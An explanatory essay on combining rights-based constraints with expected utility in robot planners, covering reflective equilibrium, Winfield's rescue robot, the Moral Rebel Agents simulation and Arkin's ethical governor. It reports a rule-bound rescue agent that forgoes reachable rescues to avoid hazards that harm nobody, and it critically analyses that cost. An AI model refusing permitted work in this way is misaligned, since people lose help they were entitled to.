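# Rights and consequences in robot planning: combining moral constraints with utility and seeking reflective equilibrium

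## Rights, consequences and reflective equilibrium in robot planning

A robot planner is the part of a robot that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Most planners rank possible courses of action by the value of the outcomes they predict. This resembles consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes makes acts right or wrong. Many moral philosophers reject this view and hold that people have rights, and that an act can wrong someone even when its outcome is better overall.

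Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make automated systems behave in morally acceptable ways, have designed planners that respect such limits. Somebody still has to decide which limits a robot should have and how firm they should be. Philosophers most often approach such questions through reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree.

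### How a planner ranks actions

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) gives a typical formal definition of a planning model: a finite set of true-or-false variables that describe the world, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state fixes the value of every variable. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds.

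Suppose a hospital robot is carrying a defibrillator to a patient whose heart has stopped, and a bystander blocks the corridor. The robot can turn back and take a longer route, or shove past and knock the bystander down. In the planning model, the shove has the precondition that the robot is in front of the bystander, and its effects are that the way is clear and the bystander is injured. Both plans reach the goal, so the goal alone does not determine which one the robot should choose.

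Designers settle it with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that says how good it is. Outcomes are usually uncertain, and the planner therefore works with expected utility. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, set out the calculation for a medical care robot. For each action the planner takes every state that might result, multiplies the utility of that state by its probability given what the robot knows, and adds up the products:

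EU(action) = Σ P(state | action) × U(state)

The planner then picks the action with the highest total. For a robot that faces a long series of choices, it can choose among whole policies in the same way. A policy specifies which action to take in every state the robot may reach.

Suppose the detour leaves a 0.4 chance that the patient dies, while the shove leaves a 0.1 chance but is certain to injure the bystander. The designer sets a death at −100 and an injury at −10. The detour has an expected utility of 0.4 × −100 = −40, and the shove has 0.1 × −100 − 10 = −20, so the planner chooses the shove. If the designer rated the injury at −35, the shove would come to −45 and the planner would choose the detour. In both cases the injury is just another negative term in the sum, and the formula doesn't include who causes the harm or whether the bystander agreed to bear it.

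### Rights and side constraints

A right, in the sense used here, is a claim that one person has on others, who owe that person a corresponding duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* contrasts such claims with liberties. A person is at liberty to scratch her nose if she has no duty not to, but she has a claim-right to scratch it only if others have a duty not to interfere. The bystander in the corridor has a claim that nobody knock him down. Baum and colleagues deny that an autonomous system is a full-fledged moral agent, so it seems more natural to place the matching duty on the hospital and the robot's designers, who keep or break it by how they set up the planner.

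Consequentialists have trouble with rights in cases such as Transplant (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007). Five people in a hospital will die without new organs, and a surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and taking his. If nothing else is at stake, consequentialism requires the surgeon to do it. Deontological theories, which judge acts by whether they conform to moral norms, forbid it. This prohibition is a constraint, a moral limit on what an agent may do even for the sake of a better outcome.

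The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known statement of the rights-based form of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described rights as side constraints, which limit what someone may do in pursuit of a goal, and he did not make respect for rights part of the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his position with a killer who is about to kill three people. A person, A, can stop the killer only by killing an innocent person, B. Nozick held that A must not kill B, even though three killings may in some sense be worse than one, because A's duty is to refrain from killing, not to minimize the number of killings.

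Nozick rejected a position he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Its supporters would count violations of rights among the bad things in the world and try to minimise the total. They would infringe one person's right whenever that prevented two similar infringements by others. Rawling argues in *Deontology* that someone who treats intentional killings as bad events may therefore be morally required to kill an innocent person if nothing else would prevent a larger number of killings.

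Nozick's argument for side constraints starts from the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Nozick argued that a society has no life of its own in which suffering and benefit could balance in this way, so a person who suffers for the general good has simply been used by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this argument suggestive but not compelling. A utilitarian can reply that it is rational to minimise harm whoever suffers it, and that choices about one's own life are just the special case in which all the harm falls on one person. Nozick also left open whether rights may be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

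Critics find moral constraints paradoxical. If violations are bad, more of them should be worse, so it seems odd to forbid a violation that would prevent a greater number of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of rights do best to treat the duties as agent-relative, meaning that each agent has a duty concerning his or her own conduct and cannot discharge it by reducing other people's wrongs. To many people this looks like an unattractive concern with keeping one's own hands clean. The complaint is especially strong for robots, since a planner has no conscience to protect. A designer who wants a constraint in a robot would do better to defend it on behalf of the bystander, whose claim it protects and who would have a grievance if the robot violated it.

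### Rights violations inside a utility function

The obvious way to make a planner respect rights is to treat a rights violation as a bad outcome and give it a large negative utility. Whether this protects anyone depends on whose violations the utility function counts.

Suppose that two other machines are about to knock down two visitors, and that the hospital robot can reach the emergency switch only by shoving one person. The designer subtracts 10 points for each injury and a further penalty w for each violation in the building, whichever machine commits it. This scoring is a utilitarianism of rights, though the designer probably didn't intend it to be. The total is −(10 + w) if the robot shoves the person and −2(10 + w) if it holds back, so the planner chooses the shove for every positive w. Raising w strengthens the case for shoving the person, because the gap between the two totals is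 10 + w.

Applying the penalty only to the robot's own shoves changes the result. Shoving now scores −10 − w and holding back scores −20, so the robot holds back once w exceeds 10. This is closer to a side constraint, but a planner that adds up its own penalties across a whole plan will still shove one person today to avoid shoving two tomorrow. A constraint that applies to each action separately rules that out.

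Baum and colleagues go further and argue that adjusting utilities is never enough. In their example, a care robot has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to return to its charging station afterwards. If other emergencies are likely, recharging can have a higher expected utility than saving this patient. They hold that the robot should stay, and that people would not trust a machine they had watched leave. They conclude that designers need explicit constraints that rule out some decisions and enforce others.

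The argument does not fully support its conclusion. As Baum and colleagues acknowledge, only some ethicists share the verdict that the robot should stay. Loss of trust is also a bad consequence, so a complete utility function would include it. Nozick supplied a formal reply as well, before he wrote his book. In *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, Nozick (1968) pointed out that a theorist can turn any moral view into something to maximise. Given a theory of which acts are permissible, the theorist defines a function that equals 1 for every permissible act and 0 for every impermissible one. An agent who maximises this function will follow the theory exactly. Nozick called such functions "gimmicky", because someone must work out the theory before writing the function down.

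The two positions are compatible once it is clear what the utility function assigns values to. Baum and colleagues assign utilities to states of the world, and a state may include a bystander's injury without including who caused it. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* assigns utilities to actions as well as facts, so its format can represent the judgment that the shove itself is bad. Given detailed enough inputs, a utility function can reproduce any constraint, but it doesn't help find the constraint. A designer who enters a number without asking whose acts it covers may get the opposite of what they intended.

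### Five ways of combining rights and utility

The hospital robot shows how the main options differ. If the planner simply maximises expected utility, it shoves.

A designer can instead forbid the shove and let the planner maximise utility over the remaining plans. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which concerns software agents that learn from rewards, states this rule for whole policies: find the one with the highest utility among those that satisfy the norms. The hospital robot then takes the detour, which keeps the bystander safe but leaves the patient's risk of death 0.3 higher than it would be with the shove.

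If the robot's own shove carries a penalty of w, the shove is worth −20 − w, and the detour, worth −40, is better only if w exceeds 20.

Under lexical priority, the planner first compares plans by how far they infringe rights and uses utility only to break ties. The name refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The robot takes the detour because that plan infringes no rights. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) applies this kind of ranking to a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. The robot's goal is to arrive without delay, its primary value is never to do anything dangerous, and its secondary value is never to annoy anyone. An adjustable "morality level" determines how many of these values outrank the goal. For an urgent delivery to an operating theatre, staff could lower the level so that arriving on time outranks not annoying anyone,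 but the paper recommends excluding the lowest setting, at which arriving on time would also outrank safety.

The remaining option is a threshold, the amount of good at stake beyond which a constraint no longer applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule against torturing an innocent person that holds when two lives are at stake but not when a thousand are. In the corridor, the shove improves expected utility by 20 points, from −40 to −20, so the robot shoves if the threshold is 15 but takes the detour if it is 25. Where a threshold should lie, and why, is disputed.

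The table compares the five rules in the original case and in a second one, where the detour leaves a 0.9 chance of death and everything else stays the same.

| Rule | Detour risk 0.4 | Detour risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility | Shove (−20 against −40) | Shove (−20 against −90) |
| Forbid the shove | Detour | Detour |
| Penalty of 25 for the shove | Detour (−40 against −45) | Shove (−45 against −90) |
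| Lexical priority for the right | Detour | Detour |
| Threshold of 25 points | Detour (gain of 20) | Shove (gain of 70) |

In these two cases, the ban and lexical priority give the same results, as do the penalty and the threshold, but other cases separate them. For example, if the robot is rolling too fast to stop and will hit either one person or two, a ban on hitting people leaves it with no permitted action, while lexical priority directs it towards the single person.

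The penalty and the threshold can lead to different choices when a plan can infringe more than one right. Suppose the detour leaves a 0.9 chance of death, shoving one person leaves 0.3, and shoving two leaves 0.1. The expected utilities are −90, −40 and −30. A penalty of 25 for each shove changes these to −90, −65 and −80, so the robot shoves one person. With a threshold of 25, both shoving plans are permitted, since they gain 50 and 60 over the detour. If the robot then maximises expected utility as usual, it shoves two people. A designer could avoid this by requiring each additional infringement to pass the threshold separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats how to reason once a threshold has been passed as an open question. It also reports an argument that a threshold which rises with the seriousness of the wrong gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that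 puts extra weight on the agent's own acts.

*Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* distinguishes infringing a right, which means crossing the boundary it protects without authorisation, from violating it, which means doing so without a conclusive justification. Lightly striking someone to save millions of lives infringes that person's right but might not violate it. Whoever struck the blow would typically still owe an apology or compensation. None of the five rules provides for this, so a hospital that lets its robot push people in emergencies would need a separate procedure for helping and compensating anyone the robot hurts.

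Designers also draw on the idea of a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty in the same case overrides it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross introduced the term in 1930. On this view the hospital has duties to both the patient and the bystander, and has to judge which is weightier in the circumstances. Nozick modelled such judgments by listing the features that make acts wrong and those that make them right, and added that an act must also be compared with its alternatives. Lying to a would-be killer about where his victim went may be permissible, but not if a few honest words would work equally well. By the same reasoning, the robot should not shove a bystander who would step aside if asked, even though saving a life outweighs causing a bruise.

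The principle of double effect sometimes permits harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but forbids using harm as a means to that end. The bystander's injury seems to be a side effect, since the rescue would go better if the corridor were empty. A robot that pulled someone into the path of a runaway bed to stop it would be using that person as a means.

### Reflective equilibrium

Arithmetic cannot show which of the five rules a hospital should adopt. The philosopher Nelson Goodman faced a similar problem about logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other. When the two conflict, people amend a rule that yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, or reject an inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this justification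 is circular but thought the circularity harmless.

John Rawls brought the procedure into moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its end point reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the procedure is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls began from considered judgments, which people reach in conditions favourable to moral thought. The person judging should be well informed and calm, and should not stand to gain or lose from the answer. A nurse who has studied the risk figures and gives an opinion some days after the emergency meets these conditions better than a relative in the corridor or a salesman for the robot's manufacturer.

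In narrow reflective equilibrium, people look for principles that match the judgments they already hold, and make only minor corrections to those judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider many rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, which may be moral (such as an account of what a person is) or scientific. Any judgment may change in the process. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process, but he thought that comparing even a few serious alternatives brought people closer to the ideal.

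Suppose that a hospital committee begins with the outright ban. In the original case the ban sends the robot on the detour, and the members agree. In the second case the detour leaves a 0.9 chance of death. After calm discussion, they are all confident that the robot should push through, since the bystander will recover and the patient on the longer route almost certainly will not. The ban forbids this, but the members trust their verdict more than the ban, so they replace the ban with a threshold. To fit both verdicts, the threshold must be at least 20 points, so that the robot still takes the detour in the original case, and below 70, so that it pushes through in the second. Further cases would narrow the range.

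The new principle then conflicts with another of the committee's opinions. The members had earlier agreed that the robot could push past a cleaner in the original case, at the same risk and with the same injury, because cleaners expect equipment to come through. The principle forbids this because it gives everyone in the corridor the same right, and a gain of 20 points does not exceed the threshold. The members look for a difference that would justify an exception, but they find that the cleaners had agreed to make way for equipment but not to let it injure them. This time the committee keeps the principle and withdraws its verdict about the cleaner.

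So far the committee has worked mostly with principles and cases. To reach a wide equilibrium, it would also have to ask whether anything else it has reason to believe supports a threshold. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, required a background theory to rest on judgments other than those that already support the principle. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the theory adds nothing to them. A member might argue that the threshold should be high because visitors will come to fear a hospital whose robots knock people down. This argument adds support if the evidence comes from how visitors actually behave. But if the member expects visitors to be afraid only because pushing people seems wrong, the committee has counted the same judgment twice.

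Critics object that this kind of agreement may be only a consistent fiction, since the starting judgments may be unsound, and some doubt that moral intuitions deserve any trust. Defenders reply that this underrates the process, which requires people to check weak judgments against everything else they believe and drop those that fail. Peter Singer has complained that the method is nearly empty because its supporters can treat any criticism as one more consideration. T. M. Scanlon accepts much of this description but points out that the method does not allow anyone to leave out a class of judgments or to declare one justified before the process starts. A designer who treats the ban on shoving as beyond question from the outset is therefore not seeking reflective equilibrium.

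Two careful committees may also reach different conclusions. A second hospital could keep the ban and decide that its members' verdict about the 0.9 case was a reaction to how dramatic the scene was. Rawls accepted that there might be no unique equilibrium even for one person. Scanlon advises tracing where two lines of reasoning diverged and asking which step looks better, while allowing that both may be justified. Allowing for two justified answers suits individuals better than hospitals, because a hospital must install one setting for everyone in the building.

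Some philosophers have therefore proposed public versions of the method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Researchers can use survey data, or interview the people a policy affects and revise their theory in response. They can also collect the public's verdicts on cases and leave the search for principles to philosophers, on the grounds that ordinary people's verdicts are less influenced by theory. That last approach gives up part of the original idea, because philosophers who find a good principle can revise their own judgments to fit it but not those of the survey respondents.

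## Rescue robots with and without moral constraints

Rescue robots face a variant of the corridor problem in which someone is in danger and the robot has to choose whether to help and what to sacrifice to do so. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and anyone nearby. A second robot, which could not detect the hole it was driving towards, stood in for a human.

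### The consequence engine

Every half second, the engine takes the current positions and headings of both robots and simulates the next 10 seconds for each possible action in turn. The simulation ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each half-second allowed 300 seconds of simulated movement, enough for about 30 actions. In the trials, the actions were moves to different points on a grid around the hole. An external tracking system supplied the robot with the location of everything, so the trials tested how it chose between actions, not how well it could perceive danger.

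The engine then scores how dangerous each outcome is. Winfield and colleagues suggest 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. They give an example with four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and accepts a collision that it could have avoided by standing still.

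This rule gives the human's safety lexical priority over the robot's, but it ranks outcomes and ignores rights. A collision scores 4 for the human whether or not the robot causes it. Winfield and colleagues compare the rule with the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They note that their robot will sometimes compromise the first half of the law to satisfy the second. This is easy to accept when there is only one human, because the person the robot bumps into is also the person it saves, whereas the bystander in the hospital corridor got nothing in return.

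The laboratory robot used a different calculation. It added a score for progress towards its own goal to a stronger score for moving towards another robot. The second score applied only when the simulation showed the other robot in danger. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that the team chose weights that gave the same priorities as the rule. This is a working example of Nozick's point that a suitable function can reproduce a ranking someone has already chosen.

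### Trials with one and two people in danger

Alone in the arena, the robot drove around the hole every time. When the team added a stand-in heading for the hole, the robot left its route and approached the stand-in. This triggered the stand-in's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole in every run. The robot then continued to its own goal.

In the third trial, two stand-ins started at equal distances from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports on his blog that in 33 runs, the robot rescued one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. The robot clearly had time to save one, but it sometimes started towards one stand-in, switched to the other almost at once, and reached neither. Its successes depended on chance, because small differences in position or timing sometimes made the engine register one danger before the other.

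The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of what the robot has already begun, so nothing makes the robot stick with one of two equally urgent rescues. Over the 33 runs it saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. If Winfield is right that there was time to save one in each run, a robot that picked either stand-in and stuck with it would have saved at least 33. The team decided against adding a rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. It seems right to let ethicists decide whom to save, but even a coin toss would have given both stand-ins a better chance than having no rule.

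### Formal verification

Trials only show how a robot behaved in those particular runs. To cover every possible run, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could analyse. A model checker is a program that tests whether a given statement holds in every possible execution of a system.

The rebuilt engine takes a list of parties in order of priority, in this case humans and then the robot. It adds up the severity of each action's predicted outcomes for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way for the robot. Of the actions left, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. Because the engine adds up outcomes for humans as a group, it would let the robot knock into one person (severity 4) to keep another out of the hole (severity 10), which a side constraint against harming people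 forbids.

Dennis and colleagues tested the engine by itself, with four abstract actions and every possible combination of falls and collisions as their outcomes. The checker confirmed that the engine selected an action it predicted would leave a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. The engine therefore applies its priorities correctly to its own predictions.

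They also placed the robot in a simple world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. Two humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step, and the robot could reach any square in one move. The checker confirmed that neither human fell if the robot had detected the danger and had a clear path to that person. It could not confirm that no human ever fell, and a further calculation put the second human's chance of falling at 0.71875. On its first move, before it could tell that anyone was in danger, the robot went to the far corner because that was the safe square nearest its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human.

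The engine had applied its rules correctly, because it forecasts only one action ahead and the first move harmed nobody. Dennis and colleagues list this short forecast among the engine's limits, and add that someone else has to supply the priorities. The proof shows that the robot follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is good or that the forecast is long enough.

### Are consequences easier to build than duties?

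In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield argued that engineers can build a consequentialist robot because a simulator can estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read the team's paper, accepted a modest version of the claim that the robot is ethical. She wrote that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration even if it cannot choose the right action all things considered.

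Published designs do not suggest that duties are harder to program than consequences. Tolmeijer et al. (2020) surveyed 15 designs based on duties and 9 based on consequences, including Winfield's. Seven more designs ranked one above the other, and six of those put duties first. This is weak evidence because papers in the field usually sketch an idea rather than supply a complete program, and a rule is easier to write down than to apply to a robot's sensor data.

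Later work by Winfield's group is a better test. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues moved the method to humanoid robots and replaced the summed score with Asimov's three laws, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and the robot protecting itself last. They did this because a single number is hard for people to interpret and hard to verify. In one demonstration, the robot walked up to a dangerous object because the stand-in had ordered it to. In another, it delayed obeying the same order until it had stopped the stand-in from walking to the object.

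Verifying the ranked rules took much longer with three options than with two. With two, the checker finished in under a minute. With three, the team stopped a first attempt after a week. They then got results in 64 to 76 hours by assuming that the comparisons between options were consistent with one another.

Under a strict ranking, the lower laws would hardly ever matter, because one option will nearly always keep the human slightly further from danger than another. Bremner and colleagues set a cut-off distance, 1.5 metres in most of the trials, so that small changes in sensor readings would not have too great an effect. Options that keep the human further than this from danger count as equally safe, and the next law decides between them.

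Bremner and colleagues also suggest that duties might seem difficult because deontological ethics judges the motive behind an action, so applying it to a machine means attributing mental states to it. This is an obstacle for principles such as double effect, which depend on what an agent intends. But a ban on shoving people requires only that the robot recognise a shove. Many duties fall between these two cases. A robot cannot keep a duty not to injure anyone unless it can predict which of its movements would cause an injury, which requires something like Winfield's engine. The engine isn't enough for a consequentialist robot either, since somebody had to decide that a fall counts as 10 and a collision as 4.

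Winfield's contrast therefore holds for duties that concern intentions, but not for duties in general. The overlap may also explain why researchers classify the same robot differently. Tolmeijer et al. count a 2018 design by Vanderelst and Winfield as consequentialist, while Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, list it under rule-based ethics because it uses Asimov's laws.

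### Moral rebel agents

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) uses simulation to compare robots with and without moral constraints on the same task, which the Bristol trials did not do. The agents control a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid. Each scenario has five victims, and the user assigns one of them to the vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a victim within 45 time units, can carry two people at once, and completes a rescue by delivering the victim to a safe haven in one corner. Five hazard zones, each four squares by four, represent dangers such as fire or flooding. The vehicle can drive through them, but doing so breaks a norm.

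All five agents set out to rescue the assigned victim but differ in when they may depart from the original plan. The last column of the table gives the share of assigned rescues that each agent completed when hazards added no time.

| Agent | Picks up other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 1.000 |
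| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 0.633 |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 0.811 |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | No | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.811 |

The three agents that pick up other victims use the same utility formula:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

When another victim is waiting within five squares, the utilitarian agent works out the utility of the state in which it has just picked that person up. If this is higher than the utility of its present state, it makes the detour. The combined agent adds a condition. Writing s for the present state, v for the other victim and s′ for the state just after the pickup, it makes the detour only if

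Allowed(s, v) and U(s′) > U(s)

Allowed means that the victim is not in a hazard zone. The dutiful agent adds another condition:

Allowed(s, v) and CanStillSucceed(s, v) and U(s′) > U(s)

CanStillSucceed means the vehicle could make the detour and still reach the assigned victim before the deadline. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assigned victim called John and two others, Sheila and Max. The combined agent detours for Sheila and misses John's deadline. The dutiful agent drives past Sheila, picks up John, and then has time for Max.

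Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent through the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. Moving into a hazard square took five extra time units in one condition and no extra time in the other.

### The cost of avoiding hazards

With the time penalty, the deontic agent completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues, the dutiful agent 81.2%, and the amoral agent 72.6%. The norm seems to have helped because the amoral agent drove through hazards without allowing for the delay they caused. A better route planner would have gone around them without any moral rules. Without the penalty, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue, while the deontic and dutiful agents completed 81.1%.

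In that condition, the deontic agent missed 189 in 1,000 assigned rescues, all of which were possible, because it avoided hazards. The five zones cover at most a fifth of the map, close to the share of victims it missed, so most of those victims were probably inside a zone the agent would not enter.

The agent doesn't seem to have been respecting anyone's right by staying out of the zone. Driving in would have wronged nobody and would not have slowed the vehicle down. Winfield's robot has the opposite priorities, since it accepts danger to itself whenever this makes a human safer. A norm against entering hazards could protect passengers, who might fairly object to being driven through a fire, but the agents also follow it when the vehicle is empty. The experiment therefore shows what can be lost by following a firm constraint, but it provides little evidence about constraints that protect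 people's rights.

### Why the dutiful agent saved more people

Without the penalty, the dutiful agent saved an average of 1.540 victims per scenario and the combined agent saved 1.361. This is surprising because the dutiful agent uses the same utility formula with an extra constraint, and constraints usually make outcomes worse.

This happens because the combined agent looks ahead only as far as the next pickup. Suppose Sheila is five squares away and collecting her would make the vehicle too late for John. The pickup adds 50 points and the journey subtracts 5, so utility rises by 45 and the agent makes the detour. John's death would subtract 100 points, but the agent ignores it because it happens after the forecast ends. The penalty for deaths could hardly have affected any detour in this experiment. All the victims had the same deadline, so if the vehicle reached one of them in time, the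 others were still alive then.

A longer forecast would probably narrow the gap. If collecting John first leaves time for Max and collecting Sheila first does not, a planner that counted rescues to the end of the mission would go to John without any commitment to him. A planner that compared whole missions could always choose the same plan as the dutiful agent, so with the same information it would never expect a lower utility. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues see limitations of "purely utilitarian reasoning" in their results. The results support their narrower statement that maximising immediate utility does not necessarily give the best overall performance.

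But if the vehicle can save either John or Sheila and nobody else is within reach, both choices end with one rescue and one death. The formula then gives both the same total, apart from differences in travel time, and only the commitment favours John.

The dutiful agent's lead is harder to interpret because this agent is also limited to picking up one extra victim per mission. The combined agent has no such limit, so it can fill both places in the vehicle before it gets to John. The limit would keep a place free for him even if the dutiful agent never checked his deadline. Running the combined agent with this limit and no deadline check would show how much the limit and the check each contribute.

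### Does the assigned victim have a special claim?

The commitment also changed which people the agents saved. Over the 1,000 scenarios without the penalty, the dutiful agent saved 304 more assigned victims than the combined agent but 125 fewer of the others, a figure found by subtracting assigned rescues from the totals. Someone who defends the dutiful agent has to explain why the assigned victims should come first.

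Muñoz-Avila and colleagues treat the assignment as a commitment arising from the user's instructions, but a commitment to the user does not automatically give John a right. He and Sheila both need rescuing, and his life is worth no more than hers. If he has a stronger claim, it must come from something about the assignment.

In a real emergency, John might have a claim to the vehicle's help. If the control room told him that a vehicle was coming, it made him something like a promise, and he may have stayed where he was because of it. Other crews may also have left him to this vehicle, so that nobody else will reach him in time. Zhong and colleagues describe what they call agent-centred deontological theories, which allow for special obligations of this kind, such as those a parent may have to their own child but not to other children. But the simulation has only one vehicle and sends no messages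 to victims, so the simulated John has neither of these grounds for a claim.

To tell whether John has a right, it helps to ask who could release the vehicle's operators from their commitment. If the control room can redirect the vehicle to Sheila without giving John grounds for complaint, the operators owed their duty to the control room and not to him. If John can object that they promised to come, he has a right, and redirecting the vehicle infringes it even if doing so is justified.

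The dutiful agent's check works as a ban, so no number of other victims can outweigh its commitment to John. Suppose Sheila and Max are together, and the vehicle can either rescue both of them or reach John in time. The dutiful agent leaves them and goes to John. Many people would probably think this wrong, even if they agreed that the vehicle should keep its commitment when only Sheila's life was at stake. A prima facie duty to John would fit both judgments, because it could decide between one life and another but give way when more lives were at stake. The designer would then have to decide how many lives were enough. The vehicle could also ask the control room to choose, though none of the five agents has this option.

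## Arkin's ethical governor for military robots

In the rescue simulation, the combined agent checks whether a detour is allowed before it compares utilities. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a similar sequence for armed military robots in 2007. The US Army Research Office funded the work, which was meant to test his hypothesis that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely in war than human soldiers.

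Arkin named the central component the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between the control system, which proposes an attack, and the hardware that would carry it out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, as the deontological, rights-based part of the design. The utilitarian part is the judgment of proportionality, which weighs expected harm to civilians against the military need to attack the target.

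### The order of evaluation

The governor evaluates an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, someone has accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need. It then runs four checks in order and stops the attack if any of them fails.

| Check | The attack can proceed only if |
|---|---|
| Identification | The robot is sufficiently certain that the target is an enemy |
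| Prohibitions | No active prohibition applies |
| Obligations | At least one active rule requires the use of force |
| Proportionality | Some way of attacking keeps civilian harm within the limit for that target |

Each prohibition is a logical statement about the situation. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, applies whenever the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. If even one prohibition applies, the robot may not attack, however important the target is. The obligations narrow the options further, since the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit an attack.

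If an attack passes these checks, the governor searches the available ways of carrying it out for one that is likely to succeed and would do the least harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance. Arkin and colleagues take this step from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that attackers must try to reduce civilian deaths and not simply tolerate them as a side effect. Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator and lets the robot's planner look for an alternative.

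Arkin's governor most resembles the hospital robot rule that bans some actions and then maximises utility among the rest. The governor adds a limit on harm to third parties, which allows more harm when the goal is more important.

### Who writes and overrides the constraints

States agree on the laws of war by treaty, military authorities write the rules of engagement for a mission, and engineers translate both into logic. Both contain prohibitions, but only the rules of engagement create obligations to use force. Arkin and colleagues found that a fairly simple logic was enough because these documents are clear about what they require and forbid. They expect health care to need a richer logic.

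Arkin and his colleagues call the prohibitions "inviolable", but this holds only for the robot. Operators can override each constraint by changing a setting that makes it active or inactive. Changing the stored laws of war requires two-key authorisation.

A separate component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot after something goes wrong. It keeps a score that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. The score rises when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted or when people criticise the robot's conduct. As the score rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, until people have reviewed what happened. Operators may be able to override these restrictions as well, if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review.

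The design therefore protects civilians better from the robot's choices than from its commanders' choices. If civilians have a right not to be attacked, the whole army must respect it, so a commander needs as much justification for switching off a prohibition as a robot would for ignoring one.

### What the demonstrations tested

Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a robot aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where its mission allowed attacks. The team had set the control system to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could restrain it. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

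This demonstration shows that the program can apply a stated prohibition to facts in its input, but not that a real aircraft could recognise the soldiers or the cemetery. It also did not test Arkin's hypothesis, because the team did not compare the robot with human soldiers. Tolmeijer and colleagues list the design among those evaluated only with example scenarios, which give a first indication of how a system works but cannot cover every situation. More than half of the designs in their survey were evaluated informally in this way or not at all.

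The prohibition that stopped the attack protects places of cultural value. If the same funeral had taken place in an open field, that rule would not have applied, and only the proportionality check could have protected any civilian mourners.

### Where rights end and weighing begins

In another scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. A prohibition drawn from the laws of war rules out any attack that would damage the hospital. No prohibition covers the apartment building, but the target is only moderately important, so the governor also rejects attacks that would damage the building. It then finds and permits an attack that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

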